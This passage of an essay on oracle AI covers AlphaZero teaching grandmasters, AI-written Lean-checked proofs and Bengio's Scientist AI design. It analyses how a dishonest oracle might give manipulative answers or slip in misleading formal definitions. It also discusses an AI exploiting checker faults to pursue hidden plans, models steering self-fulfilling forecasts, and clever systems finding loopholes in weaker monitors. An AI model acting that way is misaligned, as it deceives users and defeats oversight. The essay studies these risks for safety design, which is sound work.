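The third phase was a reasonable test of understanding, because the players could not solve the new puzzles by memorizing the earlier answers. But the study had no control group of grandmasters. When the researchers taught networks, they compared concept examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and a similar comparison for people would have helped. The players may have learned only that AlphaZero's answers tend to be quiet, surprising moves, and then looked for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with champions, who look for unusual ideas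 anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

Chance could explain more of the improvement than the published figures suggest. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error (a measure of how much such an average varies by chance) of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose by at least one puzzle on eight concepts and fell by at least one on two, for a net gain of 11. Under the usual formula, these changes give a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. Some improvement is still likely, but a few different answers could have changed the result considerably. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed.

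If the improvement is real, it shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. It does not refute Yampolskiy, who claims only that some explanations are incomprehensible. The experiment could hardly have found those, because it used only concepts that a student network had already managed to learn. The method also looked only for concepts that it could represent with a simple list of weights. Even with concepts selected this way, the players missed 27 of the 51 puzzles in the final test. The scores fit two explanations: Deutsch could blame the short lesson, while McGinn could say that some of the ideas were out of reach.

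Some of AlphaZero's strength may not consist of teachable ideas. Schut and colleagues set out to study only the part that comes from new knowledge rather than computing power. If a move works only because thousands of unrelated sequences happen to turn out well, the list of those sequences may be the only full explanation. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest for decisions like that.

### Learning from examples without reasons

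The grandmasters learned from examples rather than stated reasons, which is also how chess teachers often teach. Examples can improve someone's judgment without enabling her to justify a decision to others. An engineer who had studied hundreds of an oracle's forecasts about dams might learn to recognize a dangerous pattern of sensor readings, but she would still struggle to tell residents why they should leave. The examples also don't establish why AlphaZero chose a move. The concept's weights separate AlphaZero's preferred continuations from the others, but that doesn't prove the concept caused the choice.

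Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A grandmaster could then play Rxh5 and find out how the advantage disappears. This would provide the contrastive explanations that the fixed puzzles lacked. It is also closer to how people would use an oracle AI, since they could ask it follow-up questions.

The study tested world champions because the researchers suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn these concepts. They are the right group for testing whether an idea is beyond every human, but most people who consult an oracle would not be experts. If only a few specialists could follow its explanation, everyone else would have to trust those specialists, much as the loan applicant depends on an official to inspect the bank's software.

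Yampolskiy warns that if people get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation, as they would an oracle's, they won't notice when it starts giving wrong or manipulative answers. Chess players have some protection against this because they can play out a suggested plan and see whether it wins. Dam operators can't safely test a forecast by waiting to see whether the dam fails, so they have a greater need for reasons they can check beforehand.

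## Computer-checked proofs: being sure without understanding

In mathematics, people can check the reason for a claim completely before acting on it, and a computer can do the checking. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, and some of their proofs passed a computer check before any person understood them.

### A shortcut that cannot exist and one that does

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, written by its AI model Claude, that a certain calculation has no efficient shortcut. OpenAI released its own AI-written proof about six hours later, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

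The calculation starts from a matrix, a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant of the matrix is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. A larger matrix has one product for every way of picking exactly one number from each row and column, so a matrix with 13 rows has more than six billion products. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half.

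We can calculate a large determinant faster than that, because adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant. If we add k times the first row to the second, the determinant becomes a(d + kb) − b(c + ka). The two kab terms cancel, leaving ad − bc. By repeating this step we can turn most of the numbers into zeros, which makes the determinant easy to find. In the permanent the same two terms add up, giving ad + bc + 2kab, so the shortcut fails.

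That explains why one method fails. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no other method can calculate the permanent with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, meaning at most a polynomial such as n² or n⁵, where n is the number of rows. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be calculated within that limit, and VNP is a class that includes both VP and the permanent.

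The proofs show that no polynomial is enough. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), from computer scientists Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a constant. A polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), so the new bound is like a polynomial whose exponent k grows slowly with n. If c were 1, the bound would be n² for 256 rows and would reach n³ only at 134 million rows. The best known method takes around 2ⁿ steps, so the number of steps needed is still uncertain.

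In October an Anthropic model had found a shortcut that many theorists thought impossible. The problem, called 3SUM, asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Trying every trio takes about n³ steps, but a well-known method is quicker. For example, to find a trio containing −8 in the sorted list −8, −3, 1, 2, 5, 6, we need two other numbers that add up to 8. We start with the outermost of the rest, −3 and 6, which add up to only 3. Since 6 is the largest number available, −3 cannot belong to any answer with −8, so we move up to 1. That makes 7, which is still too small, so we move up to 2, and 2 + 6 = 8. If a sum had been too large, we would have moved down from 6 instead. Each step rules out one number, so the search takes at most n steps for each starting number and about n² for the whole list.

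Theorists came to assume that no method could bring the power below 2 by any fixed amount. They assumed the same about the power of 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places in a network of n places. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses. The new methods take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The model supplied the crucial idea, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened the proof.

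The saving on 3SUM is tiny, because the running time falls only from about n² to n^1.9992. Ignoring overheads, that saves less than 2% of the work for a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the work only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, too many to fit in the universe. The refutation matters because theorists had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support.

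### What a proof checker does

Both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions for Lean, the most widely used proof checker in mathematics. Checking a theorem with Lean involves four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, with definitions of all its terms.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean breaks the proof down into elementary steps.
4. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

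The result of a computer check does not depend on who wrote the proof. A language model can write a persuasive argument for something false, but its persuasiveness does not affect a program that checks symbols against rules.

Lean has had bugs, like all software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written its kernel in several programming languages, since two versions are unlikely to share a mistake. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the Lean versions more certain than a journal would normally demand.

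However, the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose somebody's definition of a circuit (a sequence of arithmetic steps) accidentally allowed addition but not multiplication. The permanent contains products of variables, which additions alone cannot produce. Lean would accept a correct proof that no small circuit computes the permanent, but the theorem would be trivial and would not settle Valiant's conjecture.

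NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic itself pointed out this limit and added that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out. In another case, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture is about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) says the company left it to human readers to confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture. One of its theorems also relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had put into Lean.

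Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, while the definitions of a permanent and a circuit are short. But people still have to check the definitions, especially when AI wrote them too, as it did for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. A dishonest oracle that could not make the kernel accept a false step might still try a misleading definition.

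### Four colours, and a Martian named Simon

People have argued about proofs that are too long to read ever since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that there cannot be a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Suppose there were one, and it contained a country with only three neighbours. If we remove that country, the remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the missing country, so the original map did not need a fifth colour. Appel and Haken proved that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, most of them much more complicated than this one. A computer took more than a thousand hours to check that none of these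 arrangements could appear in such a map.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, going through all of it and seeing that each step holds. Nobody had gone through the computer's part. People believed that part because a machine had run a program and reported success, so their belief in the result rested partly on an experiment.

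Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary genius among the mathematicians of Mars. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later he begins to write that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it himself. His reputation is so high that the other Martians accept these results, under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought this would no longer be mathematics. He saw no logical difference between appealing to Simon and appealing to a computer, although people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

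Simon is very close to an oracle AI, but if he had to write each proof in Lean, the other Martians would not need to rely on his reputation. They could check every proof with Lean's kernel, a small program that anyone could examine. They would still be trusting a machine, so Tymoczko's point about experiments would still apply. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a check of this kind for the four-colour theorem, using an older proof checker called Coq. That removed most of the remaining doubt about the computer's part in the proof, but it did not give people a simpler reason why four colours are enough.

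The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying a proof is only how people find out whether it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. That seems right, but mathematicians who survey a proof also tend to learn why the theorem is true, and having a computer check the proof doesn't give them that understanding.

A proof that is too long to survey in its first version may also be shortened later until it can be surveyed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge supplied about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. At five seconds a line without a break, the original would take two years and nine months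 to read, and the short version less than four and a half days.

Shorter code is not always easier to follow, because programmers can cut lines by packing more into each one. Defector's opinion piece *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* attributes some of the reduction to this. It also says that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are starting to understand the proof.

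### How much mathematicians have understood

The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared, Aaronson described their methods from what "little" he understood so far. Both proofs seemed to compress the problem and then finish with diagonalization, the technique Turing used on the halting problem. Knowing this helped him consider how the proofs get past known barriers, which are general reasons why whole families of methods cannot prove that calculations are hard. He could say why diagonalization should get past one barrier, but he could not yet explain how the proofs get past another. If understanding is the ability to answer new questions, he had some understanding after one day and knew roughly what he did not yet understand.

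A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that understanding the recent solutions might take years, although he now presumes that any proof coming directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct. Tom Gur of Cambridge likewise said that researchers need time to study the VP ≠ VNP proofs and see where else the methods apply.

The best record of how long this takes concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which says, roughly, that when 99% of the equations in a certain kind of system can be true together, no fast method can reliably find a solution that makes even 1% of them true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. That night she texted him that the paper was impossible to read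 without AI help, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, what one component was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

Just over three weeks later, Moshkovitz gave two talks on the proof. She had spent nearly all her time on it, working with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. By then she could name the main innovation, a new kind of code, show where it fits into the argument, and point out ingredients that might be useful elsewhere. Aaronson thought she probably understood the proof as well as anyone. So even with an AI model's help, a few of the people best prepared for the task needed about three weeks to understand one of the 372 proofs this well.

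Some people may not want to make the effort to understand the proofs. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, loosely based on a real dinner conversation, Lance says he can't get excited about reading the new proofs. Most are Lean-verified, so he doesn't need to read them to know the theorems are true. He says mathematicians mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving new theorems, and now they can ask an AI model to prove the next theorem instead. Bill answers that he reads proofs for his own enlightenment, as he might read a history book.

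Aaronson gives a more practical reason. People who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could use them for all sorts of new things, some of practical value. He concedes that this would not persuade anyone who is happy to let AI models both understand the ideas and apply them.

### Can someone else's word give you understanding?

Few people who believe that VP ≠ VNP have run Lean themselves. The rest believe it because somebody they trust says that Lean accepted the proof. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this sort of reliance in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*, arguing that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence, provided she has good reason to think that others have it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If each of them had to hold all the evidence, nobody would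 know the result. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things based on evidence that others hold, or some knowledge belongs only to groups.

Understanding seems harder to pass on. Alison Hills argued this in a 2009 paper on moral testimony. In her example, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend has told her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but denies that she understands why it is wrong. In Hills's account, understanding why requires the ability to follow an explanation, put it in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion from similar reasons in a new case, and Eleanor does not gain these abilities from her friend's word alone.

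One reply is that teachers give people such abilities every day by explaining things. Kenneth Boyd argued in 2017 that people can gain at least the easier kinds of understanding from what others tell them.

The 3SUM result supports both sides. Someone who has only heard that the problem takes about n^1.9992 steps can know this and repeat it accurately, but she has no idea whether the same trick would work for four numbers instead of three. Someone who learned the older, sorted-list method from somebody else's explanation could say why the list has to be sorted. If the three numbers had to add up to 10 instead of zero, she could also work out that after fixing −8 she needs a pair that makes 18.

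Hills could answer that the explanation was not enough by itself, because the reader still had to see why a sum that is too small rules out −3. That is true of every lesson. Much of the disagreement is about what "testimony" means. Hills is right if it means taking somebody's word for a conclusion, but the reply is right if it includes teaching. An oracle that gives only verdicts could therefore make people well informed without making them understand much.

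After reading a proof that a model gave them, Alman and Vassilevska Williams reached a stronger theorem that was not in it. They could not have done this by repeating what they had read, so it is good evidence that they understood the proof. But they were specialists, like the world champions who learned from AlphaZero, and the same proof would have taught most people very little.

Experts must also spend time turning such a proof into something others can read, and Aaronson sees drawbacks in how both OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged this. OpenAI posted its proofs without readable explanations, which set off a race among mathematicians to explain them for little credit. Anthropic paid Alman and Vassilevska Williams to write up the 3SUM result before the announcement, so a private company chose who would explain it to everyone else.

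### Advice that no program can check

For mathematical questions, a checker removes much of the danger in consulting an oracle, because a user who has a checked proof and has read the statement it proves does not need to know whether the oracle is honest. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat computer algebra systems, which do tasks such as solving equations, as primitive oracles for mathematics. They worry that a more general AI system could exploit faults in such a program to give answers that are hard to verify, and pursue its own plans without the user noticing. They propose connecting these programs to theorem provers such as Lean.

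The same method would help only partly at the dam. Engineers could give the oracle a formal model of how water moves through soil and ask it to prove that the foundation will give way within 12 hours. The kernel could confirm that this follows from the equations and the measurements, but not that the soil lets water through as fast as the model assumes, or that both pressure sensors are working. The proof would still be useful because its assumptions would be written down, so the engineers could send someone to test the sensors.

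Questions about medicine, policy or war usually depend much more on the assumptions. If a government asks whether sanctions will shorten a war, there are no agreed axioms from which anyone could prove the answer. The disputed parts, such as how the enemy's leaders will react, would have to be included as premises. The government would then have to rely on the adviser in the way Hardwig described, as patients do when they take medical advice they cannot check.

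Hardwig's defence requires a good reason to think that the adviser is reliable. Doctors have training, a licence, a record, and colleagues who may object. An oracle's success in mathematics would be a poor substitute, because mathematicians can discard its failures. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, and it solved roughly a tenth. A checker can pick out the valid proofs, but no program could do the same for 4,000 answers about sanctions. One result in the October release, partial progress on the Hodge conjecture, turned out to contain a sign error. Lean would reject a proof with such an error, but an equally small mistake in advice about a war might go unnoticed until the government had acted on it.

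## Scientist AI: a design for honest answers from an approximate model

When no program can check an oracle's advice, people need another reason to rely on it, and the way its makers trained it might provide one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It is the most developed design so far for an AI whose only job is to inform people.

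The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He is scientific director of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that is developing the system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) explains that LawZero thinks of agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. LawZero wants to build a very intelligent system while keeping its goals and means to a minimum.

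### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories that would explain the available data. Each theory is a set of statements about what causes what, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The world model keeps multiple theories and gives each one a posterior probability, which is how likely the theory is given the evidence.

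A theory's posterior probability depends on its fit and simplicity. Fit is how probable the theory made the observed data. Simpler theories have a higher prior, the probability before any data come in. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. Multiplying the prior by the fit gives the theory's weight relative to the others.

Suppose two theories could explain the rising pressure readings at the dam. In theory A, an old drain is harmlessly carrying away extra water. In theory B, water is washing soil out of the foundation. B takes three more bits to write down, so its prior is one eighth of A's. But B fits the readings better, giving them a probability of 16% compared with A's 3%. The weights are then 8 × 3 = 24 for A and 1 × 16 = 16 for B. If there are no other theories, A has a posterior of 24/40, or 0.6, and B has 0.4.

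The second part of the system, the inference machine, is a neural network that takes in a question, some context and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. This probability can be hard to calculate even with a good theory. For example, it is easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it rains, but working out how likely it is that rain fell, given wet grass, requires considering snow, dew, sprinklers and every combination of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible causes, so the network learns to estimate the probability without going through them all.

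Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go and the inference machine to a neural network that plays the game. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on millions of games generated from those rules. The inference machine could likewise train on imaginary cases generated from the world model's theories. That would help with rare events such as dam failures, since a theory of erosion can supply thousands of simulated ones. But any mistake in the theory will also be in the simulations.

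A language model also gives probabilities, but for words. It divides probability between "the dam will fail" and "the dam will give way" as ways to continue a sentence, although both are true in the same circumstances. Scientist AI would estimate how likely the event is, however people describe it.

### Averaging over theories

Suppose the residents ask how likely it is that somebody will die if everyone stays at home tonight. Theory A puts the chance at 0.01 and theory B at 0.5. The inference machine's answer should be the average, weighted by the posteriors:

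0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.006 + 0.2 = 0.206

Theory A is more likely to be true, and it gives a risk of only 0.01. Nearly all the danger comes from a theory that is probably false, but including that theory raises the risk from one in a hundred to about one in five. That difference would hardly matter when deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it matters when a town of 4,000 people is at risk.

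Ordinary training does not reliably produce the average. When several theories explain the data equally well, a network can score just as well by relying entirely on one of them, and it may settle on that one by chance. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training method that rewards the system for covering every plausible theory.

But the average alone doesn't show why the outcome is uncertain. A figure of 0.206 could mean that everyone agrees on how the dam works and the outcome depends on tonight's rain. Here it means that two theories disagree sharply, and an engineer can look for evidence that favors one of them. Suppose muddy water would appear at the foot of the dam with a probability of 0.1 under theory A and 0.6 under theory B. If she finds mud, the posteriors change to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the risk rises to about 0.40. If the water is clear, the risk falls to about 0.12.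 An oracle should report the theories along with the number so that she can see the inspection is worthwhile.

The weights are also less objective than they look, because the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. In a language where A and B were equally long, their weights would be 3 and 16, and the risk would be 0.42 instead of 0.206. More data would eventually outweigh this effect, but a town with a leaking dam may not have time to collect it. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but do not settle it.

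### Why perfect laws would not be enough

Even if the world model had found the exact laws of physics, the inference machine would still have to calculate what follows from them. The equations of quantum physics are short, but an exact description of n particles with just two possible states each can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

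Bengio and colleagues use this example to explain why science has so many approximate theories. Quantum equations work for small systems. For large molecules they require too much computation, so chemists rely on approximations that are less general and less accurate but a computer can handle. In a large enough living system, even chemistry requires too much computation, so scientists turn to biology. Biologists can predict how a cell will behave, but not the quantum state of its atoms.

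Scientist AI would move between levels for the same reason. To weigh a theory, it has to estimate how probable the data would be if the theory were true. A very detailed theory makes only a few exact outcomes likely, and a machine with limited computing power will often fail to find them. It then underestimates how well the theory fits the data, and a theory that needs less computation gets the higher posterior. Which theory gets the highest posterior therefore depends on the subject of the question.

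That is a sensible way to get usable answers, and AI weather models have shown that leaving out detail can improve a forecast. But the posterior then depends on the available computing power as well as the evidence. A theory in which the soil under a dam is uniform takes much less computation than one in which the soil is patchy. A system short of computing power might favour the uniform soil even if the sensor readings suggest patchy soil. Users couldn't tell this from the number 0.6 alone. They would need to know which theories the system lacked the computing power to test properly.

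### A missing theory and a wrong detail

With finite training, the system may never find a good theory, or it may find one and get the details wrong. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a landscape in which each place is a theory and its height is the theory's probability. Training is like trying to find every mountain in that landscape with very poor sight and only an altimeter. The searcher may miss a mountain completely, or find one and stop short of the peak.

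To handle wrong details, the Scientist AI proposal puts an error range around each probability. The system might report a risk of 0.206 with a range from 0.15 to 0.26, and a cautious user would plan for the upper end. This uncertainty comes from limited computing rather than limited data, so further training should narrow the range.

A missing theory is harder to deal with. They mainly suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, so that it at least does not overlook a known one. They accept that this cannot guarantee finding a better theory, and that trying every possible theory is not feasible.

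Error ranges give little protection here. Suppose the system has missed a theory C, in which a crack in the concrete is growing, and that C would have had a posterior of 0.2 and predicted a risk of 0.9. The correct average would be 0.8 × 0.206 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.34, well outside the reported range. The range reflects only how well the system has calculated with the theories it has. One could reserve some probability for "none of these theories", but nobody could calculate what an unknown theory predicts about tonight.

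### Asking for more detail

Bengio and colleagues expect people to be able to read the theories. The preference for simplicity favours short theories made up of many small mechanisms with only a few causes each, much like those scientists tend to write. If nothing compact fits the data, a theory may have to include the settings of an entire machine-learning model. Bengio and colleagues call this a last resort, since such a theory would be long and would therefore have a tiny prior probability.

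Someone who can read the theories may still be unable to follow the inference machine's calculation. A physicist who knows the equations for flowing water may judge at a glance how a stream will move, without being able to say how she did it. Bengio and colleagues think the inference machine will be similar, giving quick answers that are often more precise than anything one could work out from the readable theories but that "will generally remain uninterpretable".

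Their remedy is to have the system first summarize its reasons. A person or another AI could then question any part of the summary, then question the reply, and so on, much as scientists do when they review each other's work.

Suppose the engineer asks why the risk is 0.5 under theory B. The system replies that there is an 80% chance that erosion has reached the dam's core. If it has, the risk is 0.6, and if it has not, the risk is 0.1. She can check that 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the quick answer had been 0.3, she would know at least one of the numbers was wrong. She then asks where the 80% comes from, and the system cites a pressure reading that she can verify with a hand-held gauge.

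This closes part of the gap. The engineer began with one number she could not interpret and now has three, but one of them leads to something she can measure, which gives her a reason she can test. If her questions lead only to more of the network's estimates, she still has numbers she cannot interpret. And if each claim rests on ten others, three rounds of questions produce 1,110 claims, so she has to choose which to pursue and, like the loan applicant, may not think of the right one.

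Even if the numbers add up, the breakdown may not accurately describe how the network reached 0.5. A later version of the design, which Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026, reduces this worry by making the explanation part of the calculation. A component called the Explainer generates statements relevant to the question, the network estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several such sets to get its answer. But the network still computes each estimate internally, and the system can also give quick answers without the Explainer. Repeated questioning won't explain important answers completely, but it should make them much easier to check, which may be enough for deciding whether to act.

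### "Someone said it" and "it is true"

The 2026 paper is mostly about honesty. Language models first learn by predicting human text, and people write falsehoods, jokes, threats and sales talk. A model that imitates this text may pick up the writers' goals along with the facts.

Before training begins, Scientist AI's developers would therefore label the data to show who said what. Nearly every sentence, even "Hello!", becomes a record that a particular source said it at a particular time. The paper's example is a Flat Earth Society web page, which stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record is true because the page did state this, whether or not the Earth is accelerating. The developers reserve a separate format for plain facts, which are limited to direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements.

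During training, the system has to explain why each source said what it did. One possible explanation is that the claim is true, and the system must always assign that a probability. Suppose the company that owns the dam announces that it is safe, and a thousand websites copy the announcement. A model that imitates text will learn that "safe" very often ends sentences about this dam. Scientist AI should find that one press release explains all thousand pages, so they count for little more than a single claim by an interested party.

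Users could then ask questions in the format for facts. They would get the probability that the dam is safe, rather than a guess at what a typical writer would say about it.

Most of the data on history, psychology or politics consists of things people said, and hardly any of it is verified, so the system may not learn what "it is true that" means on these subjects. Bengio and colleagues reply that it will get practice on every subject, because it must judge the truth of every claim it tries to explain. They also expect that when many independent sources agree on a claim, the simplest explanation will usually be that it is true. Both points are plausible, but the researchers rightly treat them as assumptions to test. They also offer no guarantee that the system will arrive at moral truths. It could estimate the residents' risk, but people would still have to decide how much danger justifies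 a night in a school hall.

The marking is another weak point, because the paper specifies what it must achieve but provides no finished method. If a false sentence were marked as a fact, it would count as something the system had observed. The rule is therefore to treat a sentence as somebody's claim whenever there is doubt.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Companies also train language models on people's reactions. If users like a reply, training makes similar replies more likely, so the model can learn to flatter. The 2026 design forbids such feedback and scores the system using only a fixed set of data and the prior. It also bars developers from choosing the version whose forecasts turned out best after release, because a version could forecast well by making the world more predictable.

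They may include what happened after release as ordinary records in a later version's data. One version's forecasts could still shape what the next version learns, as the newspaper's forecasts of bank failures did. Here, though, no version would get a better score for having influenced events.

Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance, and they illustrate it with a marker that moves along a number line. At each step the marker moves one place right or left, and the forecast influences the direction. If the system forecasts a 70% chance of a move to the right, the chance becomes 70%. Every forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling.

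A system with the goal of moving the marker to +10 could exploit this by forecasting 75% for "right" whenever the marker was below 10, whether at 5 or at −5. But left and right are mirror images in this example, so a system with no goal for the marker must treat them alike. If it forecasts 75% for "right" at 5, it must forecast 75% for "left" at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +10 from both sides of zero.

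The paper acknowledges that this protection is incomplete, because the rule permits pulling the marker back to zero from either side, which is perfectly symmetrical. Real situations also have fewer exact symmetries than a number line. The rule applies to the training process and to the ideal posterior that training aims for, but a half-trained network may break it through lopsided errors.

### How unlikely is a dangerous predictor?

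Bengio and colleagues call a system "honest" if the only purpose of its answers is to give the correct posterior. An honest system can still be wrong if its data are poor. It may also fail to put into words everything its network has learned, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio (2025) accepts this limit in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, saying that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

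The safety argument concerns imperfectly trained systems. Before releasing an answer, separate code asks the system how much the release would increase the risk of some specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase is too large, the code withholds the answer. To cause serious harm, the system would thus have to understate the danger again and again, in a way that fitted together. The argument then has two steps:

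1. Among all the systems with a given training score, very few make the right combination of errors.
2. Training has no reason to pick out those few, because it never rewards a system for its effects.

Under the theorem, the chance of ending up with a dangerous system is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous systems at any training score before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

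The theorem is simple if C and R are small, but it is hard to justify assuming that they are. The paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies the system screens. To make 100 healthy users seriously ill, the system might have to pass 100 harmful replies to each of them, a total of 10,000 errors. If one system in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

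Errors in a neural network are often far from independent. A single false belief, such as that cheerful users are never at risk, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If the errors always came together, the share would be one in 100. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two extremes, and the argument depends on where it lies. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not assume independence, and that dangerous systems would be less rare if harmful errors lay in directions that training barely penalizes. They concede that nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous systems, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

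The argument depends on several other assumptions. The data must be informative and must not have been selected to mislead. At least one of the theories considered must be correct. The ideal posterior must itself be accurate enough to detect the harm in question, which it won't be if the data contain no trace of the hazard.

Withholding an answer must also be the safe option. This is true for a chatbot, but at the dam, withholding a warning could kill people. The paper notes that such cases need a separate analysis.

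LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the danger that the system develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. LawZero also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the training, but a system that withholds risky answers gives people less information than one that doesn't.

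### Cost, time and evidence

In a May 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio answered several practical objections. The host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a company using Scientist AI to monitor its existing model would have to train two models and pay for roughly twice the computing. Bengio agreed, but said that a monitor needs less computing because it specializes in predicting harm. He did not expect Scientist AI itself to cost much more to train than a language model of the same size, since only the training objective and data preparation would change. An answer that averages over many sets of statements will still take more computing than a quick one.

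LawZero cannot afford to train a system as large as the leading companies' models. Bengio hopes that results from small models will persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for a big one.

In a written summary of the interview, Wiblin reports that critics think the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late to matter because other systems are advancing so fast. Bengio replies that the work can be done in stages. An early "scrappy" version could serve as a monitor while work on the full design continued, although the mathematics probably would not apply to it. He added that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, so people should try the idea even without a guarantee of success. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it is not evidence that the design would work.

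An imperfect monitor has some value if it differs enough from the system it watches. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic, which he understood to be using its model Mythos to monitor Mythos. If a company doesn't fully trust a model, it is odd to rely on the model's judgement of itself. Bengio agreed but warned that a clever system can find loopholes in a much weaker monitor.

Another objection is that Scientist AI may not stay an oracle. A program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it grades highest. Similarly, someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve a goal, and carry out the answers. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues treated this as a danger to guard against. By the time of the interview, Bengio was working on a version that would act, because of market demand, and he believed it could keep similar safety guarantees.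 The 2026 theorem covers only the part that predicts. Anyone who wants an oracle will have to make sure nobody connects it to code that acts on its answers.

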